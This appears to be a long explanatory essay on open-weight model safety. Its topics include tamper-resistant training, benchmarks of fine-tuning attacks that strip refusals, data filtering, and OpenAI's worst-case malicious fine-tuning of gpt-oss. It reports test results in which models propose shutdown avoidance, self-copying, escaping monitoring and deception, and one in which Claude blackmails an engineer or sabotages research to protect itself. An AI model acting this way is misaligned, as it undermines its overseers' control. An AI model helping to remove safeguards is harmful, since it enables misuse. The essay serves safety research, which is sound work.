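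−η (g_h · g_o)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks as well. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the expression as a whole is positive, and each harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = U(θ) + α · P(θ) + β · cos(g_h, g_o)

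The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. P is low when the model refuses harmful requests. U pushes the model away from harmful answers at the start, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back and does more damage in the process.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, SEAM lowered a small Llama 2 model's score on general tests by less than one point, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent. After weak attacks, the model still mostly refused harmful requests. The strongest lowered its general score to below 30 per cent, near the level of guessing on some tests. No attack they tried produced a model that was both harmful and capable. They did not test very large models, and they largely left attacks designed specifically to avoid the trap to future work.

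An obvious weakness is that the attacker still has the original file and can try again with other settings, losing only the computing time spent on the ruined copy. The trap also works only if the attacker retrains the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that low-compute attacks without retraining raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, though TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same vulnerability in another model with a self-destructive safeguard and in the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

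### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Researchers who develop defences have usually chosen their own attacks and measure of success, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR.

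The tests cover nine kinds of tampering. Six retrain the model on harmful examples. Of these, two do so directly, one uses examples in French, and three also teach the model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. Another two retrain the model on harmless text from books, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last manipulates the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights.

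Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and type of retraining. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, and kept the most harmful of the rest. The limit is relative, so a model that began at 45 per cent could fall to 40.5 per cent. Without this rule, an attack can seem to succeed when it has produced a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its general ability. In the most harmful trial of one attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

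TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge. A refusal scores 0, and a complete, specific and convincing answer scores 1. Each of the 21 models averaged above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

The score combines how often a model complies with how good its answers look, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the model answered 74 per cent of the requests. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks. It still refused about one request in ten, and its answers earned nearly full marks for being specific and convincing. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, and a convincing answer can be wrong. A model can also score lower because it is less capable. The smallest Qwen base model scored 0.76 against 0.84 for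 the largest, but it refused only slightly more often, and the rest of the gap came from poorer answers.

Hardening made little difference, with TAR as a partial exception. After malicious attacks, the released TAR model still refused 38 per cent of requests, compared with 10 per cent for the unhardened original. A second automatic judge rated its average harmfulness at 0.41 against 0.76, so how much TAR appears to help depends partly on the judge. The TAR model was also much less useful before any attack. It scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 per cent for the original, and only 24 per cent with a more lenient grader that did not penalize answers for being in the wrong format.

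Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three models, using the settings the inventors recommended for models of this size. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the three models. One of these four, SDD, tries to spoil the model's answers during harmful retraining, as does SEAM, which was not among the seven. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 per cent to below 10, yet harmfulness after an attack stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered harmfulness after an attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

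Hossain and colleagues gave larger models only a preliminary check, with one or two kinds of attack, in which Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93. Size alone therefore seems to offer no protection, but the check did not include today's strongest open-weight models, which are newer. The tests also left out defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The models only answered questions and did not run as agents with tools, so the tests do not show how tampering changes what an agent does over a long task.

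### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues compared inventors' claims about their defences with outside testers' findings. Inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers put the best resistance at several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the testers' figure.

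That contrast mixes two units, steps and examples. A step normally uses several examples, and the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated used 32 or 64 per step. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples, so some of the claims may be closer to the outside findings than they look. TAR is easier to compare because both figures are in steps. Its inventors first claimed 5,000, and the defence failed at 1,000.

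Qi and colleagues suggest that developers of a defence state precisely which attacks it covers, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. An equivalent rating for a model would have to specify the kinds of tampering and the attacker's budget. It would also be harder to rely on, because someone attacking a model can work at home for months without a burglar's risk of being caught at the scene.

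Later work has not overturned these findings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of possible tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes even other researchers' reports that models trained on filtered data are more resistant.

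### What a higher cost would buy

Defenders of this research can reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it can be broken, just as a lock that an expert could pick still stops most burglars. The strength of this argument depends on how much money is involved.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose that 5,000 steps cost 50 dollars and that the attacker needs 40 attempts, the number of trials Hossain and colleagues ran, before publishing the result. Weidmann's figures average about 3,700 downloads per altered model.

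| Steps needed to remove the safeguard | One attempt | 40 attempts | Cost per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (ordinary refusals) | $0.50 | $20 | half a cent |
| 500 (roughly what outside testers find) | $5 | $200 | 5 cents |
| 5,000 (the original claim for TAR) | $50 | $2,000 | 54 cents |

If a model were a hundred times more expensive to retrain, the figure in the last row would rise to 200,000 dollars, or 54 dollars a download. That would stop most hobbyists, such as a teenager working alone, from retraining it, but not a company that sells access to the result. The increase would hardly matter to a person who expects an agent to earn money, and would matter even less to the thousands who download the finished model.

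The costs in the table also apply only if the attacker has to retrain the model. Where a cheaper method works, as in the tests by Kuo and colleagues, the true cost of removal is the cost of that method. Skilled labour and the collection of harmful examples could raise the figures. Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether collecting the examples is a real obstacle, and Hossain and colleagues needed only 1,350 of them for each harmful attack.

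The argument for tamper-resistant training is stronger when safeguards are lost by accident. Someone who retrains a model on customer-service conversations wants to keep its safeguards and won't run 40 trials to remove them. Qi and colleagues count protecting such users as real progress. Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this case with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful. With settings tuned against that attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, both of the defences they tuned left every model with a score of at least 0.82.

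A developer could therefore use such training to help careful operators preserve a model's restraint through routine changes, but a rule meant to bind unwilling operators could not rely on it.

### Refusals and goals

All these methods protect a model's refusal of harmful requests or its ignorance of dangerous subjects. None of them trains or tests a limit on how far an agent pursues its goal. These models do not learn to refuse a request such as "Earn as much as you can", so an operator could build a maximizing agent on a perfectly tamper-resistant model without tampering with it.

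It is also unclear how to extend these methods to maximizing agents. TAR needs a score that separates good behaviour from bad after an attack, and SEAM needs harmful examples that differ enough from ordinary ones for the two gradients to point in opposing directions. A bomb recipe differs from a cake recipe in its content, but the record of an agent that keeps looking for new customers may look the same, step by step, whether its owner wants ten customers or as many as possible. The difference appears only after the tenth customer signs up, and training hard against continuing past that point might also produce an agent that abandons long jobs halfway.

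## Deep Ignorance and whether restraint about goals can be locked into weights

TAR and similar methods start from a finished model and try to protect or suppress something it has already learned. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons.

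### Filtering the training text

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and the others on filtered versions topped up to the same length.

The filter has two stages. For the first, the team had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training text for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier assessed the remaining documents, and those it rated as likely to contain the unwanted content were dropped. This stage can keep harmless documents that contain several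 of the terms, such as a hospital history that mentions several pathogens. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models had learned. Its multiple-choice questions cover fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

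### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The team then attacked the models by retraining them on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful requests scramble its internal processing. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

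The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about 100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and they expect obtaining the training text to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But later attackers could reuse what the first one paid to produce, as they can with stripped models.

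The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, alongside audits with full access to the model. The institute helped run the Deep Ignorance experiment, so its endorsement is not independent. It is also hard to tell how far companies have adopted the technique. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly afford it but were "incredibly secretive" about their training.

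Later experiments make the size of the effect less certain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in, out of the training data of small models. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting it, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

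The added steps thus made the attack take 20 times as much training, but only 3 times as much in the smallest model, so the method may work better in larger models. Both amounts are still tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance. The measures differ, which probably explains much of the gap. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs the facts to answer an exam question.

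*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that rescaling some weights, which takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged, could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage in short retraining runs on the Deep Ignorance models. If that also holds for longer runs, these models' resistance did not come from the text missing from their training data.

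### When the model can look things up

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

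O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument works for a malicious person who wants instructions, but it is weaker for an unattended agent that does the searching itself and acts on what it finds. A filtered model might still be bad at searching. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers in their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test in large ones.

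### Missing knowledge and trained disposition

Deep Ignorance itself contains evidence that filtering does not work for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the Deep Ignorance team, make the same distinction after reviewing a wider set of experiments. They add that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics.

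Restraint about goals is a behaviour, and it is harder to filter for than toxicity. A model that could not try to earn as much money as possible would have to lack some ability that this requires, such as planning ahead or trying again after a failure. Repair manuals, recipes, business news and biographies all teach these abilities, and an agent that fixes software is useless without them. No list of key terms would find documents that teach a model to continue past its target and nothing else.

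The operator also supplies the goal in the prompt, just as the abstracts were supplied in the test with biology papers. Filtering the training data cannot stop an operator from writing "as much as you can". The model would need to recognise an unlimited goal and either decline it or set its own limit. Both are forms of refusal, and ordinary refusals are quick to remove.

A developer could still filter knowledge of some of the means out of the training data. An agent that knows nothing about breaking into computers has fewer ways to get money, whatever its goal. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems. If it can, a maximizing agent would be less dangerous, but it would still maximize its goal and could look up some of the missing knowledge.

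The argument also assumes that a disposition is shallow enough for retraining to change it easily. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false if a developer trained the disposition in early or deeply.

### Qwen3 under opposite instructions

The easiest way to change a model's disposition is to add a few sentences to the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much this affects Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, gain access rights, escape monitoring or deceive someone. Hoscilowicz ended each scenario with one of two sets of instructions. The first was to complete the objective without interruption and preserve the ability to act. The second was to be transparent, accept being overridden,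 and not deceive, self-copy or resist shutdown. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed this kind of power-seeking.

| Qwen3 model | Power-seeking answers when urged to keep going | When told to accept oversight | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
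| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |

4B and 30B are model sizes in billions of weights. The Base models have only been through pretraining, the Instruct models have also learned to follow instructions, and the Thinking models have learned to reason at length before answering. The gap is about twice as large for the 30B Instruct model as for the 30B Base model, so training a model to follow instructions made it easier both to restrain and to push towards power-seeking in this test. With the restraining ending, the 30B Instruct model refused about a fifth of the scenarios and gave an acceptable answer to most of the rest, so refusals explain only part of the low rate.

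The test is small. This model's percentages correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, so a few of the 76 scenarios probably dropped out. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between models mean little, as Hoscilowicz also warns. There is no result without either ending, so the test does not show how these models behave by default. The restraining ending also names the behaviour the judge looks for, so the low rate partly measures how well a model follows explicit prohibitions.

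A bigger limitation is that the models only wrote text. A model may be unable to carry out the plan it writes for copying itself, or it may write an obedient answer and then act differently once it has tools. Some agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues only appeared to comply, and InstrumentalEval would have marked them as harmless. The InstrumentalEval results are good evidence that a short instruction changes what Qwen3 proposes, but weaker evidence about what a Qwen3 agent would do over a long run.

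### The steerability dilemma

Hoscilowicz uses the results to describe a dilemma. A developer wants a model to be steerable, so that it stops when told to and accepts correction, but also wants it to resist attackers who steer it towards harm. Developers and attackers use the same techniques, prompting and fine-tuning. These are available to everyone who downloads an open-weight model, so a model that is easy for its developer to steer is also easy for others to steer.

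Maximizing agents make the dilemma worse because an operator who sets an unlimited goal may not be an attacker in the usual sense. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to sell as much as possible is using it as intended. A model that resisted such goals would have to overrule its user on an everyday request, and many users would switch to one that did not.

One proposal is to distribute the model in encrypted form, so that people can run it on their own machines but cannot alter it. Hoscilowicz notes that computing on encrypted numbers is still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, and Casper and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of millions of weights. Even if it became practical, the operator would still write the prompt and could use it to give the model a goal to maximize.

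OpenAI has published evidence that training can make a model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer towards good advice. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to strengthen traits such as honesty, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. This material made up 5 per cent of the training mix. When they told the model to play a careless medical adviser, its average score on health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the score of a comparison model trained without the material fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Telling the models to be careful advisers raised both scores by about 0.09.

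The same team also retrained models to give bad medical advice, as an owner of the weights could. On a test of general misalignment, the model with the strengthened traits lost 0.08 points, while the comparison model lost 0.36. On HealthBench, which tests the medical advice itself, they lost 0.31 and 0.35. The traits limited the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects but hardly protected the behaviour the retraining targeted. An operator who retrains a model to pursue unlimited goals is targeting the restraint itself, so the HealthBench result is more relevant.

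The comparison model in the retraining test had not been through reinforcement learning at all, so Jagadeesh and colleagues cannot say whether the chosen traits or simply a large amount of reinforcement learning made the difference. They call the evidence preliminary. Their attack used one kind of harmful data, and they did not try to train the traits out directly.

### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

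If a disposition is easy to remove because developers add it late, they could try adding it early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size as those in Deep Ignorance and based their unfiltered comparison on a Deep Ignorance model. They had language models write millions of documents (news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction) in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

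The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options, where the bad option would help an AI with almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. On scenarios the documents covered, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with the added documents. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. Average scores on general ability tests dropped by up to 4 percentage points.

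Tice and colleagues also tried the Deep Ignorance approach. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate only from 45 to 31 per cent, much less than adding good examples did. This fits the distinction between knowledge and disposition, since a model that has read nothing about AI systems resisting shutdown can still work out that staying switched on would be useful.

They tested the method against two kinds of retraining that matter for open weights. Retraining the models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions left their rates of bad choices roughly unchanged, so the good disposition survived ordinary retraining. In a separate test, they retrained the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Every model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and the models trained on good examples did not consistently do better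 than the rest. One of them, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, recommended "absolute censorship". The method therefore does not prevent an owner of the weights from deliberately making the model worse.

That kind of retraining can be very short. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that became misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 steps of training on insecure code, although stopping at step 8 still taught them the task and kept them aligned. The comparison with the 10,000 steps in Deep Ignorance is inexact because the experiments used different models and measures. But the attacker's material is also much easier to get. Tice and colleagues used harmful advice from GPT-4o, while the biology attack required thousands of scientific papers.

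*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a better result with a related method, which inserts short reflections on safety into the pretraining text. After harmful retraining, the model still complied with few unsafe requests, while two comparison models complied with more than 75 per cent. But in this test the defender mixed about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and started each answer with a marker that prompts a reflection. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can require both measures, but an attacker with a copy of the weights would leave them out, so the result does not apply to downloaded models.

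### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has tried to make good behaviour more robust by teaching its model Claude the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone to protect itself or its goal. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

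A much smaller set of quite different examples, in which people asked for advice about their own dilemmas, did equally well. The model trained on it also did better in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

One variant resembles the case of a maximizing operator. Its training examples paired an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" with a well-behaved response, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour further. Training can therefore give a model some restraint that persists even when it is told to act without restraint, at least while nobody changes the weights.

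Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning. But Anthropic ran that training itself and rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the earlier training, whereas an owner of the weights would train against it. Claude is a closed model, and there seems to be no published test of whether reasons are harder to train out than rules. The harmful retraining that defeated the models of Tice and colleagues would be an obvious first test.

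### Removable modules

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, which may discourage developers from using it. A developer that wanted to give virologists the full model and publish a version without virology would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a method that produces both versions from a single training run.

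The GRAM method adds a small group of extra weights to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology weights to make predictions, but the training program changes the virology weights more often and sometimes freezes the general ones. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology weights. Deleting them leaves a model that performs much like one trained without virology text.

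Roland and colleagues built such models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. In a model with 800 million weights, they made virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code removable. They also tested whether retraining a model on a removed subject would restore its ability. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a model trained to suppress the subject after learning it recovered almost completely. The gap between reduced and full models widened with size, but larger reduced models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

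Of the methods aimed at later misuse, GRAM is the most natural fit for open weights, because a developer can delete a module before publication and the attacker never receives it. But the experiments cover subject areas, and documents can be labelled by subject. To build a removable module for unlimited goals, a developer would need text that teaches a model to pursue more without end but not to plan or persist. If the module absorbed planning too, deleting it would ruin the agent for bounded work. If planning stayed in the general weights, the published model could still pursue an unlimited goal given in its prompt.

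## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the marginal risk of open weights

If an operator can remove a model's restraint, the developer's last effective decision is whether to publish the weights. Developers who publish often argue that people can already get much of the same help from a search engine, a closed model or last year's open-weight model, so one more release changes little. The risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it is called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for estimating marginal risk, and OpenAI made the best-known such estimate before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

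### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their procedure from computer security. One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find weaknesses in other software:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources. In the example, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them.
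3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with such a model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Google was already using language models to help explain how suspected malware works.
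6. State the assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, and that they will invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models run on an ordinary laptop and let non-experts make pictures of a particular person. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, had left at least one step incomplete. They stress that those six studies are insufficient to show that open weights add risk, but that the gaps do not make them wrong.

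The result of the fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any capable agent adds a great deal of risk compared with a web search, but an open-weight agent adds only the risk that a closed provider would have prevented if the baseline is an equally capable closed model that the operator could rent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

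Kapoor and colleagues list other limits of the procedure. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot determine whether a model should be released, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of. In a footnote, they also exclude "speculative AI takeover scenarios", which include the worst outcomes people fear from maximizing agents.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

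OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end chip, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of how dangerous someone could make the model, so the team tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b it could.

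OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a skilled team with good training software, its own data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Most tests of tamper resistance assume a far poorer attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker at the upper end of the assumed budget could therefore have paid for the whole training run.

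Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in two subjects.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss on public and private sets of questions and taught it to search the web while answering. Early experiments had shown that models trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

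For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately insecure program to retrieve hidden text. It had access to a command line with standard security tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so it used o3 as the baseline for absolute risk. For marginal risk, it used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

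| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below o3, about level with the open-weight models |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (a strong individual), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
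| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below o3, above all three open-weight models |

In the model card, o3 ranks first on the practical-knowledge test as well, but those results are for a slightly different version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

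The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level challenges the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

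OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI then published the weights.

The part of this conclusion about marginal risk is fairly solid. OpenAI did not give the three rival models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

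The absolute part is harder to check. The non-profit METR (2025) reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3 and its rivals, but not with the threshold that mattered for the release.

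### What OpenAI did not test about autonomy

OpenAI's rules also cover a third category, AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for this category. They argued that gpt-oss was not close to High in it, and that a little more training was unlikely to improve the model much because it had already been trained extensively on software and research problems. They did test the released version and the version without refusals on tasks that included fixing bugs, reproducing AI papers and repeating code changes that OpenAI engineers had made. On the code changes, gpt-oss scored two points below the closed model o4-mini.

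These tests measure whether a model can do an engineer's work, not whether an agent could earn money, rent a server, copy itself or pursue an unlimited goal for weeks. The High level for self-improvement is also the wrong threshold for judging those abilities, because it requires a model to help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. An agent could fall well short of that and still run a small online shop.

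The cybersecurity runs give some indirect evidence that an agent built on the model would have been a poor maximizer in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, ignored hints, and gave up too early on approaches that were working.

But further training might have fixed them. Z.ai later made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this more than doubled the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. This weakens the assumption that more training adds little to an agent's abilities, although Z.ai has a large laboratory's resources and an attacker with a few million dollars might not be able to do the same. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario also excluded actors with bigger budgets, such as a biology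 start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result for others to build on.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

A marginal-risk estimate goes out of date when the models it compares do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a newer estimate for cybersecurity. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

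AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck there lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The difference matters for a maximizing agent because earning money legally requires long-term planning but not hacking.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to similar conclusions. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6. But the distance from the best closed models varied widely with the kind of work:

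| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting whole programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 almost matched the frontier on exam questions but scored about half as high on rewriting programs and on ExploitBench. CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test private, so developers cannot train their models on it. A release assessment that relied on exam questions would overstate how close an open-weight model is to the frontier as an agent.

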